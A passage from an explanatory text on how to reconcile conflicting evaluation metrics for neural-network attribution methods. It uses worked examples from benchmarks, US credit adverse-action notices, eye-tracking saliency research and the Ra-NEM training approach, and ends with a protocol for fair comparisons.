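Dropping metrics that fail basic checks removes some disagreements, but sound metrics can still rank the same methods differently. Researchers have tried averaging the rankings, choosing a metric to suit the use, deriving a separate attribution map for each metric, and training a method to score well. Each approach solves part of the problem, but someone still has to make a choice that more data would not settle.

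### Averaging two rankings

Anyone who averages two rankings has to decide how much each one counts. On CharacterTrajectories, Mercier and colleagues obtained very different rankings from Infidelity and Sensitivity. Give Infidelity a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and Sensitivity the rest:

$$\text{average rank} = w \times \text{Infidelity rank} + (1 - w) \times \text{Sensitivity rank}$$

The lowest average wins. Only three of the twelve methods ever win:

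| Method | Infidelity rank | Sensitivity rank | Average rank | $w$ = 0.1 | $w$ = 0.4 | $w$ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 12 | 1 | $1 + 11w$ | **2.10** | 5.40 | 8.70 |
| FeatureAblation | 4 | 3.5 | $3.5 + 0.5w$ | 3.55 | **3.70** | 3.85 |
| Saliency | 1 | 6 | $6 - 5w$ | 5.50 | 4.00 | **2.50** |

Dynamask and FeatureAblation tie when $1 + 11w = 3.5 + 0.5w$, which gives $w$ = 2.5/10.5, or about 0.24. FeatureAblation and Saliency tie when $3.5 + 0.5w = 6 - 5w$, which gives $w$ = 2.5/5.5, or about 0.45. So Dynamask ranks first below 0.24, FeatureAblation between 0.24 and 0.45, and Saliency above 0.45.

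Even equal weights favor one method, Saliency, whose average rank is 3.5 against 3.75 for FeatureAblation. That result depends on which other methods are in the benchmark. Without GradientShap, which ranks 2nd on Infidelity and 11th on Sensitivity, FeatureAblation would move up to 3rd on Infidelity. Its average rank would then be 3.25, ahead of Saliency's 3.5, although neither method's scores would have changed.

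Averaging scores instead of ranks moves the boundaries again. If each metric is rescaled so that its best score is 0 and its worst is 1, Saliency comes first at any weight above about 0.19. Saliency has worse Sensitivity than FeatureAblation, but the difference is small compared with how poorly methods such as KernelShap score, and ranks don't reflect the size of these differences.

The weight on accuracy reflects how much accuracy someone would give up for stability. An engineer who needs similar recordings to produce similar explanations has reason to choose a low weight, while a developer looking for a fault in the network has reason to choose a high one.

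Seven of the twelve methods can be ruled out without choosing how to weight the two metrics, because for each of them another method is at least as good on both metrics and better on one. That leaves Dynamask, Occlusion, FeatureAblation, InputXGradient and Saliency. Occlusion and InputXGradient never have the best weighted average, but they can still be sensible choices. For instance, someone who requires one of the two best Sensitivity ranks would prefer Occlusion to Dynamask for its better Infidelity. Ruling methods out this way is only as reliable as the ranks. FeaturePermutation is ruled out because of its Infidelity rank, although its maps are almost the same as FeatureAblation's and the difference is probably noise.

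### Reporting the spread as well as the mean

Klein and colleagues object to averaging raw scores because metrics have different units and a few extreme values can dominate the result. LATEC, their benchmark, uses this procedure instead:

1. For each metric, standardise the scores and take each method's median for every combination of dataset and network.
2. Average these medians, then rank the methods under that metric.
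3. For each property, such as faithfulness, report the mean, median and standard deviation of a method's ranks.

The standard deviation shows whether the metrics agree about a method. These are the robustness ranks of two methods on images:

| Robustness metric | GradientShap | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | 9 | 1 |
| Sensitivity | 7 | 1 |
| LATEC's Continuity (not the smoothness metric) | 6 | 13 |
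| Relative Input Stability | 1 | 11 |
| Relative Output Stability | 1 | 12 |
| Relative Representation Stability | 1 | 12 |
| Mean | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Standard deviation | 3.3 | 5.2 |

Integrated Gradients has a mean rank of 8.3, although no metric ranks it near 8th. The standard deviation of its ranks is larger than the 4.9 expected from random ranks, so the mean is a poor summary of them.

GradientShap's better mean comes from the last three metrics, which all compare the relative change in the map with the relative change in the input, the output or the network's internal representation. If these three counted as one metric, the means would be 5.8 for GradientShap and 6.7 for Integrated Gradients. Without them, Integrated Gradients would lead with a mean of 5.0, against 7.3 for GradientShap. Including several similar metrics gives their shared design more weight, even unintentionally.

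In LATEC, Klein and colleagues label disagreement about a method as high or low by comparing its spread with the spreads of the other methods, using the top and bottom 15% as cut-offs. Some methods will therefore count as having low disagreement even if the metrics disagree about all of them.

Averaging over datasets and networks before ranking also hides any reversals in rank between them, so readers have to look for those in the separate tables. A method can also rank first without being good. Klein and colleagues state that their benchmark compares methods with each other and doesn't establish how faithful or robust any of them is.

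### Counting wins across test cases

Duan and colleagues combine test cases instead of different properties. Each case is one dataset, one network and one order of removal, and there are 26 cases. Their score, Meta-Rank, starts from $P_{pq}$, the share of cases in which method $p$ beats method $q$, and converts it into log odds. It then looks for one score $\kappa$ per method such that the differences match:

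$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \ln\frac{P_{pq}}{1 - P_{pq}}$$

If $p$ beats $q$ in 20 of the 26 cases, their scores should differ by ln(20/6), or about 1.20. Eight methods form 28 pairs, so eight scores usually can't match every pair exactly.

Running the formula backwards makes the leaderboard easier to read. The last column shows how often each method should beat the one below it, according to the difference in their scores:

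| Method | Meta-Rank score | Implied wins over the next method |
|---|---|---|
| InputXGradient | 2.32 | 56% |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 | 73% |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 | 76% |
| Saliency | −0.05 | 54% |
| LRP | −0.22 | 51% |
| Guided Backpropagation | −0.26 | 67% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 95% |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 | |

InputXGradient's lead over Integrated Gradients corresponds to fewer than 15 wins in 26 cases, which could easily be due to chance. Saliency, LRP and Guided Backpropagation are practically tied. The scores add up to zero, so a positive score means a method is better than the average of these eight. The leaderboard doesn't include a random map, so a positive score doesn't show that a method is better than random.

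This system scores a consistent reversal as a tie. Suppose method A beats method B in all 13 cases that remove the most relevant pixels first, and loses in all 13 that remove the least relevant first. A then wins half the cases and the log odds are zero, the same as for two methods that each win half the cases by tiny margins. Yet anyone who knew which removal order suited their purpose could easily choose between A and B.

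The selection of cases also weights the results, since 10 of the 26 cases use satellite images and only four use the scene photographs of Places-365. All 26 cases remove pixels in the same way. Duan and colleagues expect a wider range of cases to cancel out the bias this causes, but that requires the bias to vary from case to case. If the replacement value always favours maps of contributions, as a zero baseline does in a linear model, adding cases will not cancel the bias. The three methods at the top of the leaderboard all produce maps of contributions.

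### Choosing by use: US credit notices

Shanklin and colleagues think purpose should decide the metric, and they test this view on a case where the law regulates the explanation. A US lender that rejects an applicant must send an adverse action notice that states the "principal reasons" for the rejection. The requirement dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms, but the requirement and its official interpretation still apply.

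Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons given in an applicant's notice. They group related features into factors, such as credit history, and select an approved reference profile. They compare the applicant's log odds of default with the reference's and use Shapley values to divide the difference among the factors. The notice names the $k$ factors with the largest shares.

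Shanklin and colleagues rewrite this selection rule as a faithfulness metric, using the three choices that they find inside every metric. For a notice $N$ that names $k$ factors, the score is

$$\mathrm{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{\lvert N \cap D\rvert}{k}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the log odds of default, $D$ is a random group of factors drawn with Shapley weights, and $x^{\setminus D}$ is the application with those factors set to the reference's values. A notice scores well if the risk falls most when the group contains many of the factors the notice names. The bank's procedure selects exactly the notice with the highest score, so we can ask whether the law or the purpose of the notice supports each choice.

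#### What the law and the purpose support

The official interpretation says that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a plausible reason is not enough if the model did not use it. Congress wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, which would not work if they could substitute a harmless reason for the real one.

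A lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the notice, the lender therefore claims only that certain factors mattered most, not how much each one mattered. A metric such as Infidelity, which checks the size of every effect, would test more than the lender claims.

Shanklin and colleagues also favour a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show applicants where they fell short. To see what this changes, suppose each missing year of credit history adds 0.2 to the log odds of default, and each percentage point of available credit in use adds 0.04. An applicant has a two-year history and uses 60% of the available credit.

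| Reference | Its history and credit use | Effect of history | Effect of credit use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 3 years, 35% | 0.2 | 1.0 | High credit use |
| Very strong applicant | 15 years, 20% | 2.6 | 1.6 | Short history |

The second notice draws attention to a 13-year gap that the applicant didn't need to close. Wells Fargo's procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but the published example uses the 75th percentile of each predictor.

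The legal support for this choice is weaker than the practical argument. The official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable comparisons, one with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and one with all applicants, so it permits a reference near the threshold but does not require it.

#### What stays open

Neither the law nor the purpose settles how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short history and high credit use raise the log odds by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each regardless of the other factors.

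| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | **3** | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | **2.5** | 2.5 |

A notice that gives two reasons would name late payments and recent inquiries. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than correcting either named factor.

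Ranking factors by the last column can also select a less helpful pair. It would name the short history and the high credit use, but improving both lowers the log odds by only 4, compared with 5.5 for the two factors in the Shapley notice and 7 for the late payments and one of the interacting factors. Shanklin and colleagues add a case in which the penalty applies if *either* of two factors is bad. Improving one alone then changes nothing, so this ranking would give both factors a score of zero.

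The best notice therefore depends on whether applicants are more likely to correct one entry or several, and on whether the aim is to catch errors or to guide improvement. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open and do not examine whether a correlation is the right way to assess and combine the comparisons. Few other uses of attribution have rules this detailed, so knowing the purpose will usually narrow the choice of metric even less.

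### A separate map for each metric

Researchers who predict where people look in a picture had a similar problem. They call their predictions "saliency maps", which are unrelated to the Saliency method. A leading benchmark scored these maps on eight metrics, and the ranking of the prediction models changed considerably from one metric to another.

Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, trace much of this conflict to the habit of scoring one map under every metric. They ask each model for a probability density $p$, which gives the chance that a person will look at each point. From this density they derive a different map for each metric $M$:

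$$s_M = \arg\max_s\ \mathbb{E}_{D \sim p}\left[M(s; D)\right]$$

Here $D$ is a set of points where people look, and $s_M$ is the map with the best expected score if the density is right. The solutions for three metrics are:

| Metric | What it measures | Best map |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized scanpath saliency | The map's average value at the points people looked at, in standard deviations above its mean | The density itself |
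| Correlation coefficient | Correlation with a blurred map of those points | The density with the same blur (approximately) |
| Shuffled AUC | Whether the map tells those points from points that people tend to look at in any picture | The density divided by the general tendency to look at the centre |

In a simulation, researchers drew 1,000 sets of 100 points from a known density. Even so, no single map was best on all seven metrics they tested. Each derived map scored best on the metric it was meant for.

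They then compared six models on 1,003 photographs that 15 people had looked at. Rankings based on the original maps were inconsistent, but all seven metrics ranked the models in the same order when applied to the derived maps, with a model called DeepGaze II first.

The derived maps are only as good as the density they come from. One model, AIM, scored better on normalized scanpath saliency with the blurred map, because blurring improved its inaccurate density. Five of the six models did not produce densities, so Kümmerer and colleagues had to convert those models' maps with a correction fitted to the same photographs.

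#### Could attribution methods do the same?

When methods disagree because some report slopes and others report contributions, their outputs could be converted to the same units before they are compared. In the pump example, dividing the Integrated Gradients contributions by the readings gives (3, 1, 1, 0), the ideal map for resetting one reading at a time. This lowers the Infidelity under the unadjusted formula from about 37 to 0, although only the units have changed. The conversion fails when a feature equals its baseline, because it would divide by zero, and it magnifies errors when the two are close.

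An attribution method could predict the network's output for any set of features, and the evaluator could derive the best map for each faithfulness metric from these predictions. In the four-feature model, a single table of outputs gives a different best map for each of the three metrics. LIME already fits a model that makes such predictions, but reports only its coefficients.

Unlike eye-tracking researchers, who must run an experiment to learn where people will look, an evaluator can run a network on any altered input. With unlimited computing, every method could therefore use the network to find the same ideal map for each metric. A useful contest would have to limit how often each method may run the network, then test its predictions on altered inputs that it has not tried.

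Deriving a separate map for each metric also can't reconcile faithfulness with Sensitivity or Continuity. The eye-tracking metrics all compare a map with where people looked. Sensitivity compares a map only with other maps from the same method, so the map derived for it would be a useless constant. The main conflict in Mercier and colleagues' benchmark, between Infidelity and the other two metrics, would remain.

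### Training a method on the metric

A developer can also build the metric into the method. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, do this with Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to score the pixels of an image. The second network reads the classifier's internal signals, and the classifier itself does not change. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose a random number $k$ and keep the $k$ highest-scoring pixels.
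2. Fill the other pixels with zeros, a blurred copy of the image or random noise.
3. Adjust the second network so that the classifier gives its original answer a higher probability.

The area under the Insertion curve is the average of that probability over all values of $k$, so sampling $k$ at random gives an unbiased estimate of the area. Added noise and a smoothed cut-off allow gradients to be calculated even though each pixel is either kept or replaced.

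Møller and colleagues tested the method on four ImageNet classifiers and 1,000 images that they had not used for training:

| Method | Insertion minus Deletion (higher is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | **0.494** | **0.152** | **0.004** |
| Information Bottleneck Attribution (three classifiers only) | 0.455 | 0.189 | 0.240 |
| RISE | 0.422 | 0.362 | 12.835 |
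| Integrated Gradients | 0.374 | 1.298 | 0.092 |
| Saliency | 0.294 | 1.332 | 0.008 |

Ra-NEM is about 3,000 times as fast as RISE, but it does not always score better. It ranked first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues think this happens because Ra-NEM predicts each map in a single pass without testing it on the image, so it sometimes highlights the wrong area.

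#### How circular is the result?

The lead on Insertion and Deletion mainly shows that the training worked. Occlusion has a milder form of the same advantage on metrics that remove regions. To see whether the result depends on the baseline, Møller and colleagues repeated the evaluation on one classifier, ConvNeXt, with three kinds of replacement:

| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
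|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The methods rank in the same order with all three kinds of replacement, although Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur. But Ra-NEM was trained on these same three kinds, so the test does not show how well it would do with a kind it was not trained on.

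The training also always keeps the top pixels and never removes them while keeping the rest. The paper's formula for the deletion curve removes the *least* important pixels first, which makes it Insertion run backwards, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues' Deletion removes the most important first. In the four-feature example, the best pair of features to keep was different from the best pair to remove, so good results when keeping the top pixels do not guarantee good results when removing them.

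This makes the Minimal Deletion Set the most informative extra check. It measures how much of the image must be removed before the classifier's prediction changes. On ResNet-50, the share was 17% with Ra-NEM, 24% with RISE and 31% with Integrated Gradients. On ConvNeXt, it was 21%, 44% and 53%. Ra-NEM therefore seems to find pixels that are necessary for the prediction as well as pixels that are sufficient for it. However, the check still replaces removed pixels with zeros, which Ra-NEM was also exposed to in training.

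Ra-NEM also passes the test with random weights, as the rank correlation between its maps before and after randomisation is only 0.051. Passing is weak evidence, because random weights scramble the internal signals that the second network takes as input, so its maps would almost certainly change.

Møller and colleagues point out that only the order of Ra-NEM's scores has meaning. A Ra-NEM map therefore shows which pixels matter most but not how much each one contributed, so Infidelity would not be a suitable test of it.

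Training on a metric makes sense when the metric matches the user's question, as it did in the test with birds, frogs and captions. But once a developer has trained a method on a metric, a good score on that metric is no longer independent evidence for the method. A stronger test of Ra-NEM would use replacement values absent from its training, or a classifier with a planted shortcut.

### A short protocol

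Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Among other things, researchers should state the exact output they explain, what counts as a feature, the baseline, the random seeds and the variance. They should also report a randomisation test and at least one metric each for faithfulness and stability. This information would make many reversals easier to diagnose. But the checklist does not stop researchers from choosing the metrics after they have seen the scores, and a fair comparison of methods needs stricter rules:

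1. State what the map is supposed to tell its reader. It may give the size of each effect, the order of the features, or a selection to keep or remove. Convert slopes and contributions to the same units, and leave out methods that do not answer the question.
2. Fix the metric, the baseline, the features and the methods' settings before calculating any scores. If several baselines are reasonable, name them all in advance and publish the results for each.
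3. Score a random map and a map that ignores the model alongside the real methods.
4. Repeat any score that involves random draws, and treat methods as tied if the gap between them is no larger than the variation.
5. Publish every planned ranking, including the reversals.

The pump example shows why the third step needs both controls. The simplest map that ignores the model ranks the readings by size, in the order 2, 3, 4, 1. Removing them in that order lowers the alarm from 7.5 to 3.5, then 1.5, 1.5 and 0.

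| Map | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.25 |
| Size of the reading, ignoring the model | 1.63 |
| Saliency | 2.00 |
| Random order, on average | 2.81 |

Saliency scores better than the random order but worse than a map made without using the model. A benchmark with only a random control would have made saliency look more informative than it is on this input.

Using the same random perturbations for every method helps with the fourth step. Identical maps then receive identical scores, which would have exposed the unexplained gap between FeatureAblation and FeaturePermutation. Simply drawing more perturbations takes much more computation, because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. Reducing the error to a tenth would take 10,000 perturbations instead of the 100 that Mercier and colleagues used.

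Sarpong and Commey suggest an order for investigating why two methods disagree about a prediction, and it also works when two rankings disagree. The first step is to check that both rankings are based on the same output and features. The next is to compare the baselines and how features were removed for each. The last is to rerun the calculations with a larger computational budget to see how much of the difference is approximation error. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks is real.

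The last step guards against selective reporting. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) shows how easily this could happen. Elangovan and Ting trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much each network's attribution maps overlapped before and after fine-tuning. Higher overlap means a more stable explanation. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

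| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | **0.777** | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | **0.690** |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. A company selling InceptionV3 could publish only the LayerCAM results, and a regulator could not tell from them that another standard method ranks the networks differently.
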